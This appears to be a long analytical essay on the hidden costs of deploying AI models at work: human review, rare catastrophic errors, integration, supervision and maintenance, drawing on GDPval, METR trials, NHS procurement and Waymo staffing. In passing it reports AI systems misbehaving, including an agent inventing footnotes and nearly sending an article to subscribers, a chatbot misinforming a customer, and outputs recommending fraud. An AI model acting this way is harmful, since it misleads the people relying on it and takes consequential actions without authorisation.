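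Review now takes up more than half of the total time. Raising GPT-5.5's win rate to 100% would save another 61 minutes per task, and halving the review time would save almost as much, 54.5 minutes. It is unclear whether reviewing newer models' output takes 109 minutes. People may need less time if there are fewer faults to describe, or more if the remaining faults are harder to find.

A company could shorten human review by having software do part of it. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between human graders. But this grader could compare the model's work with a professional's finished work, which a company would have only if it had already paid someone to do the task. The grader also matched human judgement less well on outputs from OpenAI's more capable models, and the paper excludes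 12 of the 220 tasks because the software could not grade them reliably.

Checking takes less human time when the model inspects its own work. When the researchers told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. At 404 minutes a task, that gain saves about 20 minutes of a professional's time, nearly half of what GPT-5 saved before this change. Serious formatting errors still affected 64% of its PowerPoint files, down from 86%.

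Teams can also review only some outputs. OpenAI's communications team, for example, let an agent handle low-risk speaking requests and sent the others to a person.

OpenAI still uses GDPval to study demand. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), OpenAI's economists compared GPT-5.6's gains on the benchmark with growth in the use of its leading models across 19 kinds of department. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in benchmark gains account for only about 12% of the variation in usage growth. The correlation could also be due to chance, because the sample is so small.

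### Rare errors with large consequences

The formulas set the cost of every rejected output equal to the cost of redoing it. This works for a dull report, but a wrong diagnosis can do harm that far outweighs the time needed to write a correct one. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs catastrophic, meaning that using them would be harmful or dangerously wrong. The paper's examples include insulting a customer, recommending fraud and suggesting actions that would cause physical harm. GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, so about 1.8% of all its outputs, or one in 55, were rated catastrophic.

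The expected loss per task, L, is the probability that a catastrophic error gets past the reviewer multiplied by the damage it does. Suppose that each missed error costs the company $30,000 and that the reviewer misses one in ten. Both figures are invented. With catastrophic errors in 1.8% of outputs, L is 0.018 × 0.1 × $30,000, or $54 per task. One try with GPT-5 saves $54 per task, so these errors alone would cancel the saving.

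Without the review, the company in this example would save the $86, but every catastrophic error would get through and L would rise to about $550 per task, more than the $361 a professional charges for the work. If each error did only $1,000 of damage, L without review would be $18, and the company might reasonably accept the risk. The damage varies enormously between occupations, so a single average for all 44 would be of little use.

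A better model saves more before such losses are subtracted. GPT-5.5 loses about 15% of comparisons. If 3% of the losing outputs were still catastrophic, L would be about $14 per task with the same reviewer and the same damage, out of a saving of about $217. But nobody has published the share for GPT-5.5, and it could be higher or lower than 3%. Patwardhan and colleagues also did not measure how often the professionals' own work contained catastrophic errors, and that rate would have to be subtracted from the model's.

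Rare errors are also hard to measure with a benchmark of this size. If a model produced no catastrophic outputs on 220 tasks, its true rate could still be as high as 1.4%, at 95% confidence. If each catastrophic error caused $30,000 in damage, that rate would cost an average of about $410 per task without review. A company that wants to stop checking outputs therefore needs evidence from many more cases than a benchmark like GDPval can supply.

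### What the calculation leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge omissions that make AI look worse than it is. Their estimates leave out the time companies already spend checking human work and the possibility that the human's work is unsatisfactory. The formulas also include the cost of a full redo even when a quick correction would be enough. The professionals in the study were unusually experienced, so the median wage probably understates what they charge. Higher wages would raise H and R together, increasing the saving in dollars but hardly changing the ratios.

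Other omissions favour AI. The formulas leave out the cost of catastrophic errors, as the paper says, and the costs of integration and upkeep. The tasks also come with unusually complete instructions. To test how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. In a workplace, a person would have to either accept a lower w or spend time writing fuller instructions, and the formulas don't include that time.

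The self-reported completion times could be too high or too low. If professionals overestimate how long their work takes by a quarter, the true H is 323 minutes, and one try with GPT-5 saves only about 13 minutes.

### What happened when developers used AI

GDPval's savings come from a formula, and nobody in the study did their work with the model's help. METR tested how AI help affected real work in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks that they needed to do on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours on average. For each one, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

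The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

METR also analysed recordings of the developers' screens. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing output and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it produced. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes. This is substantial, but it cannot account for the whole slowdown, especially as the AI also saved the developers some typing and searching.

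The AI was at a disadvantage because these developers knew their projects very well and already worked fast, and because many of the projects' requirements were unwritten. METR warned against applying the result to other developers or to later models. But its developers would have reported that AI saved them time, and this gap between belief and measurement may be more general. It matters because many estimates of AI's benefits come from asking users. When it launched GPT-5.2, for instance, OpenAI reported that the average ChatGPT Enterprise user says AI saves 40 to 60 minutes a day.

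METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

These estimates are probably too low, because the developers chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI probably helps most on those tasks. Some developers refused to take part at all for the same reason, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made it harder to recruit people willing to work without AI. Developers who run several AI agents at once also find it hard to say how long any one task took. METR concluded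 that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much. It decided to redesign the experiment.

The follow-up makes it hard to use the 19% slowdown as evidence about current tools. The original trial still shows that people can lose time to review and correction without noticing, and that a model can score well on programming benchmarks while slowing down the people who use it.

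### When a colleague does the repairs

When an employee passes on a poor AI-written report, the colleague who receives it may have to fix it, and L should include that cost.

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 survey by BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. They asked 1,150 full-time US employees about "workslop", their word for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. About 40% said they had received some in the previous month. Each case took an average of just under two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000 employees.

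These numbers are less reliable than METR's. Respondents estimated the time from memory, and METR's developers misjudged even work they had just finished. Recipients also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and a survey that introduces an unflattering name for bad work may lead people to remember more of it. Most importantly, the survey does not compare this time with the time people spend repairing poor work that colleagues produced without AI, and some of the $9 million would probably be lost even without AI.

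Even if we accept the estimate of just under two hours per repair, a repair doesn't take much longer than the 109 minutes GDPval's graders needed to judge one output. Reviewing every output for that long just to spare colleagues such repairs would save time only if nearly all unreviewed outputs needed one. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different kinds of work, but it suggests that long reviews are worth the time mainly where an uncaught error would do far more damage than a few hours of lost work.

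## The one-off cost of integration

In GDPval's cost calculation, a professional sends the model a complete request and gets a finished file back. Before a company can do this every day, it has to connect the model to its own records, software and rules. The company pays this integration cost, I, only once, so the integration cost per task falls as the model does more tasks.

### The work before the first task

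Most integration projects involve some version of the seven steps below. The table shows what each step involves for supplier invoices and how GDPval lets the model skip it.

| Step | In the accounts department | In GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and cleaning data | Merge duplicate vendors, fill in missing tax codes | Experts attach the files the task needs |
| Access and permissions | Let the agent post invoices, but not change a supplier's bank details | The model can open every file; the benchmark excludes tasks that need personal data |
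| Connecting software | Link the agent to the ledger and the document archive | The model hands in a file; the benchmark excludes tasks in proprietary software |
| Writing down unwritten rules | Record which suppliers may round their freight charges | The prompt gives the full context |
| Building tests | Collect past invoices with known correct outcomes | Professionals supply a finished version and judge the model's against it |
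| Security and legal approval | Check where invoice data goes and who answers for a wrong payment | No real company is at risk |
| Changing the procedure | Decide who reviews postings, and when | The task ends when the model submits its work |

Patwardhan and colleagues list most of these exclusions as limitations of the benchmark, along with tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people.

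Several integration steps involve little or no programming. *VITAL* (2026) reviews work on validating AI agents in drug development. Of the sources it covers, 83% mentioned integration with regulated workflows as a challenge, and 81% mentioned data access and confidentiality. Because these percentages count mentions, they show that the problems are common in a strictly regulated industry but don't measure their cost.

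A company also needs tests based on its own cases, because it can't predict its acceptance rate from a public benchmark. Without such tests, it learns the rate only when staff start rejecting outputs. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the team behind Hyperscribe, an agent that works inside electronic health records, built a benchmark with its own scoring rubrics. The team runs the whole benchmark on every change to the agent's design before releasing it.

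An organization may need to change its procedures even when the model works well. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult that responds to clinicians' notes with a green, yellow or red signal. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda found that the red alerts were generally high in quality but that clinicians often ignored them. An alert is of little use to someone who writes up the visit after making the decisions, so Penda coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit and consult the tool before taking the next step. It also discussed real cases in training sessions and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. These efforts took staff time and did not involve changing the model.

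Small firms face the same work with fewer people. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an industrial case study, concludes that a small firm can run an agent on its own computers, but it is "not a plug-and-play solution". The engineers handed the agent everything, including trivial changes, which made them less efficient and the model less accurate. A short introduction to the tool wasn't enough to prevent this, so the study recommends training sessions with exercises and time to practise.

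### Context that nobody has written down

GPT-5 did worse on GDPval's shortened prompts, which left out formatting details and advice on how to approach the problem. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates can't be compared with the 39% in the cost analysis. The test was also mild, because the model still received the right files.

The cost of supplying missing context depends on whether the context is the same for every task. If every report needs the same format, someone can write the format down once, and that hour counts as an integration cost. If each task needs different background, someone has to supply it every time, so the cost per task doesn't fall as volume grows.

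People write enormous numbers of emails, each taking only minutes, but a single integration gives a model only part of the information it needs to write them. In 2025 Epoch AI published one researcher's list of emails that a model could not have answered alone. To reply about a possible job, the model would need to know whether the researcher was interested and when they were free. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what people had said in an earlier conversation. A company can easily connect a calendar, but capturing conversations is much harder because it would mean regularly recording people in person, which creates privacy and security problems.

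Some rules are also hard to convey through examples. When Hong and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many samples of Epoch's style, it produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. A company in this position would have to work out what its designers do and put it into words, or tolerate a lower acceptance rate.

### The cost of automating visual tasks

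In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues built the fullest early model of how these costs affect automation. They studied computer vision, software that recognises things in images, because its costs were better understood than those of language models. They used a US government database of occupations to pick 414 tasks that this software might do, such as checking that trays contain the required items.

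They first estimated how accurate a system would have to be by asking people familiar with each task for the highest error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. They got an average of nine answers per task, and the average required accuracy was 92%.

The study then estimates the cost of building and running a system that accurate. Its engineering figures come from a single earlier project, a forecasting system that took six months to build. Six IBM engineers worked on it full time at $40,000 a month each, alongside four of the client's engineers and, for a small part of the time, an expert in the subject. The project cost $1,765,000, about 82% of which paid for the IBM engineers, and maintenance cost another $242,840 a year. The model also includes the cost of training and data, which rises steeply with accuracy. In its formula, halving the error rate takes about 320 times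 as much data. Computing for everyday use costs at most about $0.40 for each hour of human work replaced.

Finally, they compared the total cost over five years, discounted at 5% a year, with what each firm pays people to do the task. Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 and spending about 6% of their work on checking the quality of ingredients. Automating the checks would save roughly $14,000 a year. Even the cheapest system in the study, which a small team builds with free data and computing, costs $165,000 to set up and $122,840 a year to maintain, more than eight times the saving. On these figures, a bakery would need about 55 bakers to justify the cheapest system and about 220 for the full engineering project, before paying for data. Svanberg and colleagues call this break-even size the *minimum viable scale*.

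Visual tasks make up 1.6% of US pay outside farming, and firms would save money by automating only 23% of that, or 0.4% of all pay. Yet a computer that runs for $0.40 an hour would cost less than practically any worker. Comparing only run costs with wages can therefore greatly overstate how much work is worth automating, at least when each firm has to build its own system.

The estimate is reasonably robust to changes in the assumptions. Cutting engineering costs to a fifth, or halving data costs, raises the share to 33% at most. With the cheapest system it reaches 49%, but maintenance makes up about three-quarters of that system's five-year cost, so integration costs alone do not explain the remaining 51%. Firms also vary greatly in size. Some tasks are not worth automating even with a system that costs $1,000 in total, while others would justify one costing more than $100 million.

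Scale has a much larger effect. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If one system could do each task for the whole economy, the share of visual work that is profitable to automate would rise from 23% to 88%. Sharing systems within each industry would be enough for most of that gain. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that such sharing will happen quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, firms may not want to share their data, and suppliers have to win over customers one at a time.

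The study predates today's general models, which can do many visual tasks without the special training whose cost it estimates in detail. Svanberg and colleagues expected better general models to reduce costs in this way. They also expected language models to transfer between firms more easily than vision models, because language generalises better and companies already have plenty of text. Renting a general model spreads the cost of training it over many customers, but someone still has to clean each customer's records and write down its rules. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the same team call this work "last mile" customisation, and they still expected it to be expensive.

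The engineering estimate could be too high or too low, since it relies on only one forecasting project to cost 414 visual tasks. A team with current tools might need far fewer than six supplier engineers, but the project's staff list contains only engineers and a subject expert, with no one to handle legal approval or train users.

Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, returned to the question in 2026 and let firms automate part of a task. They found that about 11% of pay for visual tasks was worth automating at the level of a single firm, mostly through partial automation. This doesn't mean that automation became less attractive after 2024, because their survey of 3,778 respondents set a higher standard for the AI by asking for workers' typical error rate instead of the worst acceptable one. They also counted only the visual part of each task, and took the costs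 of engineers, data and computing from the earlier study. They expect the share to be considerably larger for language models but don't estimate it.

### How many tasks repay the cost

If we leave out upkeep and uncaught errors, each task saves wH − M − R, and the break-even volume is the integration cost I divided by that saving. With GPT-5's figures from GDPval, the saving is about $54, so a hypothetical $60,000 integration pays for itself after about 1,100 tasks. If the acceptance rate were 80%, the saving would be $202 and the break-even volume would be about 300 tasks.

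| Integration cost | Tasks needed at 39% acceptance | Tasks needed at 80% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 (invented) | 1,100 | 300 |
| $165,000 (small team in Svanberg and colleagues) | 3,100 | 800 |
| $1,765,000 (full project in Svanberg and colleagues) | 33,000 | 8,700 |

GDPval's tasks take people nearly seven hours each, so one person could do about 300 in a year of 2,000 working hours. A $60,000 integration therefore needs almost four years' worth of one person's tasks to pay off at the lower acceptance rate, and one year's worth at the higher rate. The full project would need 110 years' worth at the lower rate. A large bank might have that much work of one kind, but few small firms would.

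Current models are probably closer to the right-hand column. Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models, lists scores between 79% and 86% for five recent models on GDPval's public tasks. The same models score between 58% and 65% on Mercor's extended version. If 65% were the acceptance rate, the $60,000 integration would need about 400 tasks. A company's own work is new to the model, so the lower scores may be the better guide.

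Upkeep raises all of these numbers. If it costs $30,000 a year, as in the invoice example, a company needs about 150 tasks a year at 80% acceptance to pay for upkeep, or about 560 at 39%. Only tasks beyond those help repay the integration.

The cost of integration is harder to recover on rare tasks because it is spread over fewer results. It is also harder to recover on varied tasks, even when there are many of them, because each kind needs some work of its own. Suppose that $40,000 of the $60,000 pays for work that all kinds of task share, such as the software connection and the security approval, and $20,000 pays for rules and tests that fit only one kind. A department with 1,200 tasks a year, all alike, recovers its $60,000 in three months at 80% acceptance. If the same department has twelve kinds of task, with 100 of each, integration costs $280,000 and takes 14 months to recover. At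 GPT-5's 39% acceptance, recovery takes 11 months if the tasks are all alike and more than four years if there are twelve kinds.

Work that looks uniform from outside can vary in practice, and clinical notes are an example. Kupferschmidt and O'Doherty (2025), in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, report on 20 clinicians who had taken part in pilots of two AI tools for writing notes, one general-purpose and one trained on past documentation. Workflows differed so much that the clinicians needed flexible tools and the freedom to use them in their own way. Notes seem ideal for automation because doctors write so many of them, but a hospital that counts every note towards one break-even volume may be counting several kinds of task.

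A company can also skip most of the integration and have employees paste the files and background into a general chatbot for each task. If this takes 20 minutes at GDPval's average wage, it adds about $18 per task, so a $60,000 integration that saves those minutes pays off only after about 3,400 tasks. An employee with a chatbot can therefore be cheaper than an integrated system for rare or varied work. However, this is assistance rather than automation, because a person still works on every case.

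### Chest scans in English hospitals

Public hospitals in England have one of the better-documented timelines for integrating AI. In July 2023 the National Health Service (NHS) launched a £21 million programme to bring AI into chest diagnostics at 66 trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. That is about £318,000 per trust, though the money was not only for integration. For *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff and suppliers, observed meetings and read planning documents in ten of the programme's twelve regional networks.

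The programme expected to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December. The three networks the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. Some sites began using AI in May 2024. By November, 24 of the 66 trusts had it running in clinical services. By June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start, 43 had it running and about a third were still without it.

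Some of the delay came before work on the software began. Each network had to assemble a panel with clinical, technical and purchasing expertise to compare between four and nine bids. Panel members complained of too much technical documentation and said that suppliers had hardly adapted their bids to local IT systems. Losing bidders asked for explanations, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks could not sign contracts on behalf of their trusts, so some had one trust sign first and the others adopt its contract, while elsewhere each trust arranged its own.

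After that, each trust had to connect the tool to the systems that store its scans and patient records, complete its own safety and data protection checks, and train its staff. The networks in the study chose only two suppliers between them, so many trusts were installing the same products, but they still had to repeat much of the work because their IT systems, data quality and approval rules differed. This is a problem for the 88% estimate, which assumes one system can serve everyone without such repetition.

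Other organisations may move faster than hospitals, which have strict rules and overworked staff. The programme's original timetable was also very short, and much of the delay may have been waiting rather than work. The evaluation did not measure what the work cost, and *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, the plan for its next phase, describes the evidence on real costs as limited. The programme also did not aim for full automation. Staff had to assess each scan themselves before they looked at the AI's reading, so the tools could only add to the existing checks.

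Waiting can also be expensive. In the invoice example, the larger company saves $52,000 a year before integration costs. If it went live 18 months late and didn't keep the system 18 months longer to make up for it, it would lose $78,000 in savings, more than the $60,000 it spent on integration.

### Agents that use ordinary screens

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, so a company that uses them may not need to build a special connection to its software.

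Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an attempt in February to have such agents publish an article. They had to move a finished text from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform, which takes a person about two hours. Much of that time goes to working around quirks of the software. For example, Substack has no tables, so staff insert screenshots instead, and they have to add footnotes by hand. Claude, working through a browser extension, struggled even to copy the text and ended up reading it one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Epoch's researcher gave AI a 10% chance of managing the whole job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

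Agents have since become much better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Furze (2026), an education consultant who tried the newest agents, judges the problem mostly solved in *Computer Using AI is Solved*. February's failures are therefore poor evidence about current agents, although a company would still want someone to check the results of an agent that scores 72.6%.

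An agent that could use screens perfectly would remove the need for a software connection, but people would still have to clean the records, write down the rules, build the tests and get approval, unless agents could do those steps too. Permissions may also become harder to set. A dedicated connection can limit the agent to a single operation, such as posting an invoice, while an agent with a clerk's login can do anything the clerk can, including by mistake.

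If the software connection accounts for $20,000 of the $60,000 in the invoice example, doing without it lowers the larger company's break-even volume from about 23,000 invoices to about 15,400. The smaller company would still lose money because of upkeep, even if integration were free.

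## The continuing cost of supervision and maintenance

Unlike integration, upkeep costs a company money every year the system runs. If upkeep costs $40,000 a year and the system does 1,000 tasks a year, that is $40 per task, which reduces the saving from trying GPT-5 once on each GDPval task from $54 to $14. At that rate, a $60,000 integration would take more than four years to pay for itself.

| Tasks a year | Upkeep per task | Left of a $54 saving (39% acceptance) | Left of a $202 saving (80% acceptance) |
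|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $160 | −$106 | $42 |
| 500 | $80 | −$26 | $122 |
| 1,000 | $40 | $14 | $162 |
| 5,000 | $8 | $46 | $194 |

The $40,000 is hypothetical but not excessive. At GDPval's average wage, it would pay for about 750 hours of work a year, or 14 hours a week. That is one part-time job overseeing a thousand GDPval tasks, which would otherwise keep three or four professionals busy full time.

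### What remains after the outputs are checked

Some cases don't fit the normal procedure, so the company has to keep someone available to take them over from the agent.

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, estimate how often this would happen in a process much like the invoice example. They used a public log of 251,734 purchasing cases at a multinational company, which records steps such as creating an order, receiving goods and clearing an invoice. They built a simple simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and ran it on the rest. At each step, the agent takes the action that most often came next in the same situation. It hands the step to a person if the situation is rare in the log, a lot of money is at stake, or the next action is too hard to predict. They measure this last condition in bits of entropy, where two bits is the uncertainty of a choice between four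 equally likely actions.

| Uncertainty the agent may act under | Human interventions per case | Cases with no wrong automatic step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

Fewer interventions mean more errors. At two bits, only 16% of cases had neither a human intervention nor a mistake. If each intervention cost $1, the amount the invoice example allows for one review, replacing that review with 2.26 interventions would raise the larger company's total from $4.00 to $5.26 per invoice.

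These results are probably too pessimistic about current agents. The simulated agent only counts past cases, while a language model could read the invoice and the contract. A step also counts as wrong whenever it differs from the log, even if it would have worked just as well. People already handled many of these steps before agents were introduced, so not every intervention is an extra cost. But the least predictable steps were changes to approvals, cancelled goods receipts and changes to delivery settings, and an agent would plausibly need help with those.

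Other problems can't be seen by checking outputs one at a time. Suppose the agent used to hand one invoice in ten to a person and now hands over one in fifty. Each approval may look reasonable, and only someone who follows the totals will ask why the rate fell. Someone also has to take over when the system stops, because suppliers expect to be paid during an outage. The company also remains legally responsible for what the system does. Pal and Bhattacharya cite Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline, not the maker of the software, was liable for negligent misrepresentation.

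### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument about this kind of work comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. A designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, whether or not people do them well. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

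Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over from a machine, so the operator needs more skill than in normal running. Yet an operator who has spent months watching the machine has had little chance to practice those skills. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

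Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

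Professionals quickly lose practice as the model's acceptance rate rises. A professional can do about 300 GDPval tasks a year. At GPT-5's 39% acceptance rate, someone who handles that many with the model still does about 180 of them by hand, but at 99% they would do only three.

Recent medical evidence supports the claim about fading skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Before the tool was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies done without the tool. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

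Bainbridge also reports an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The slowdown in METR's first trial with software developers may have had a similar cause, though reviewing the AI's output explained only part of it.

Unlike a problem at a power station, an invoice can usually wait until tomorrow, so a clerk who takes over has time to look things up. Bainbridge thought manual takeover was workable where a process could be left alone for several minutes, and recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. The loss of skill is harder to avoid. One remedy she suggested is to let operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift. If a company kept 50 of its 1,000 tasks for practice, it would give up about $2,700 a year in savings with GPT-5.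 With a model whose work was never rejected, it would give up about $13,700, or about $274 for each task done by hand.

### How many people watch a driverless car

Driverless taxis are one of the few automated services with published staffing figures. When a car can't proceed, or its software can't reliably determine how to, it contacts a remote assistant, who sees the car's sensor data and gives advice but usually doesn't steer.

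In 2023, the chief executive of Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, said that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023), and a spokesperson said that a session typically occurred every four to five miles. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that the company had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The New York Times, quoted on DSHR's Blog (2023), counted 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, at least 22 times as many, so counting only the remote assistants would miss most of the staff. The larger figure presumably includes the people who cleaned, charged and recovered the cars.

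Waymo, the largest US operator, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that in February it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Human Progress quotes a commentary that compares Waymo's ratio with the roughly one operator per three cars that Chinese regulators long required, and with the one per 20 that the Chinese company Pony.ai reported in early 2025.

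Filling a post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or slightly more than four full-time employees. Waymo's 70 posts therefore need almost 300 people, about one for every ten cars. This staffing comes to 1.8 minutes of an assistant's paid time per ride, which costs about 74 cents at an assumed $25 an hour. Including empty trips, the average ride accounts for ten miles of driving, which would take a driver half an hour at 20 miles an hour. On these figures, remote assistance uses about 6% of the labour that driving would.

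Supervision can be cheap per task, at least for a service that does the same job 400,000 times a week. Waymo had about 4,000 cars by October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's ratio of assistants to cars, that fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty. An accounts department with one agent can't share a supervisor among 40 agents, so it has to find someone who is free when the agent stops and knows what to do.

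Staffing ratios don't show how often self-driving cars need help. US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for this information in February 2026, and all seven refused to give it, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars continuously, which avoids the difficulty of staying alert for long periods, but a person who joins partway through a difficult situation has little time to understand it. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in control rooms, where operators arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

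### How companies supervise AI agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) conducted the best survey of office and software agents, *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had agents in use and surveyed 306 people who build them. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Each question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

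In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. If an agent needed 40 steps to settle a disputed invoice and stopped every ten, a person would have to intervene three times before it finished. Of the systems, 74% use human judgement for checking and 52% use another language model, often together with people. Only 42% use fixed rules, which suits the work, since a rule can confirm that a form is complete but not that a reply to a customer is sensible.

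One agent described in the interviews investigates faults in running software and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the software itself. Another prepares insurance approvals for clinicians in a fixed order, first looking up the patient's coverage, then reviewing medical necessity, then identifying risks. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the sequence of work in advance like this. Only one let its agent explore freely, and that team confined the agent to an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

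Teams chose these limits because they valued predictable behaviour more than autonomy, so the limits don't measure what the models could do. Many of the models were also from mid-2025 or earlier, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and companies may allow longer runs now. The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks and included only systems that had reached at least the pilot stage. Pan and colleagues are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which would be better evidence than builders' reports on their own work.

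The teams said that computing cost very little compared with the experts whose time it saved, and those with slower agents reported that the agents still worked about ten times faster than people. Companies were evidently willing to pay for supervision where the saving was large. The survey did not measure how many hours supervision took.

### Why a working system needs repairs

Ordinary software gives a rough idea of how large maintenance costs can be. In surveys of data-processing departments in the late 1970s, Lientz and Swanson found that staff spent about half their time maintaining existing programs. Only about a fifth of that work was fixing faults. Most of it was improving programs or adapting them to new circumstances, so a company that counts all maintenance as a burden ignores the benefits. Maintenance has a similar share in Svanberg and colleagues' model, where it makes up about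 41% of the full engineering project's cost over five years, before discounting.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes further costs of systems that learn from data. *Technical debt* is programmers' term for the future work that a quick solution creates. Sculley and colleagues wrote that as little as 5% of the code in a mature system may do machine learning, while the rest moves data in and out and connects the parts. Ordinary software has boundaries that let a programmer change one part without touching the others, but a learned model mixes all its inputs together, so changing one input can alter how it uses every other. They call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Other teams may also start using the model's output without telling anyone, and an improvement to the model can then break their work.

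A company that rents a language model doesn't have to train it, which removes some of these costs. It still has to maintain the connecting code and the data. A prompt also has the same weakness as a learned model, because a sentence added to correct how the agent handles one kind of invoice may change how it handles another.

Input data changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. A supplier redesigns its invoices, or a warehouse starts recording deliveries in boxes instead of units. A clerk would probably recognize that an order for 40 chairs and a receipt for ten boxes could match. The agent may also recognize this, or it may flag every delivery from that warehouse as a discrepancy until someone investigates.

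*Software interfaces* change when a supplier updates its product. The best precedent is robotic process automation, the software robots that many companies adopted in the 2010s to repeat clerks' clicks and keystrokes. The robots find each button by its position on the screen or its internal name. If an update moves or renames the button, the robot stops or types into the wrong field until someone repairs its script. In a 2019 survey by Pegasystems, which sells automation software, 87% of respondents had experienced robot failures, and 41% said that managing the robots took more time and resources than they had expected. The survey did not separate failures caused by changed screens from other failures.

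An AI agent that reads the screen can usually find a button that has moved, so it should need fewer repairs of this kind. But it may misread a renamed field and carry on with the wrong data, whereas a robot that can't find its button stops. Bainbridge warned against such hidden failures when she wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously.

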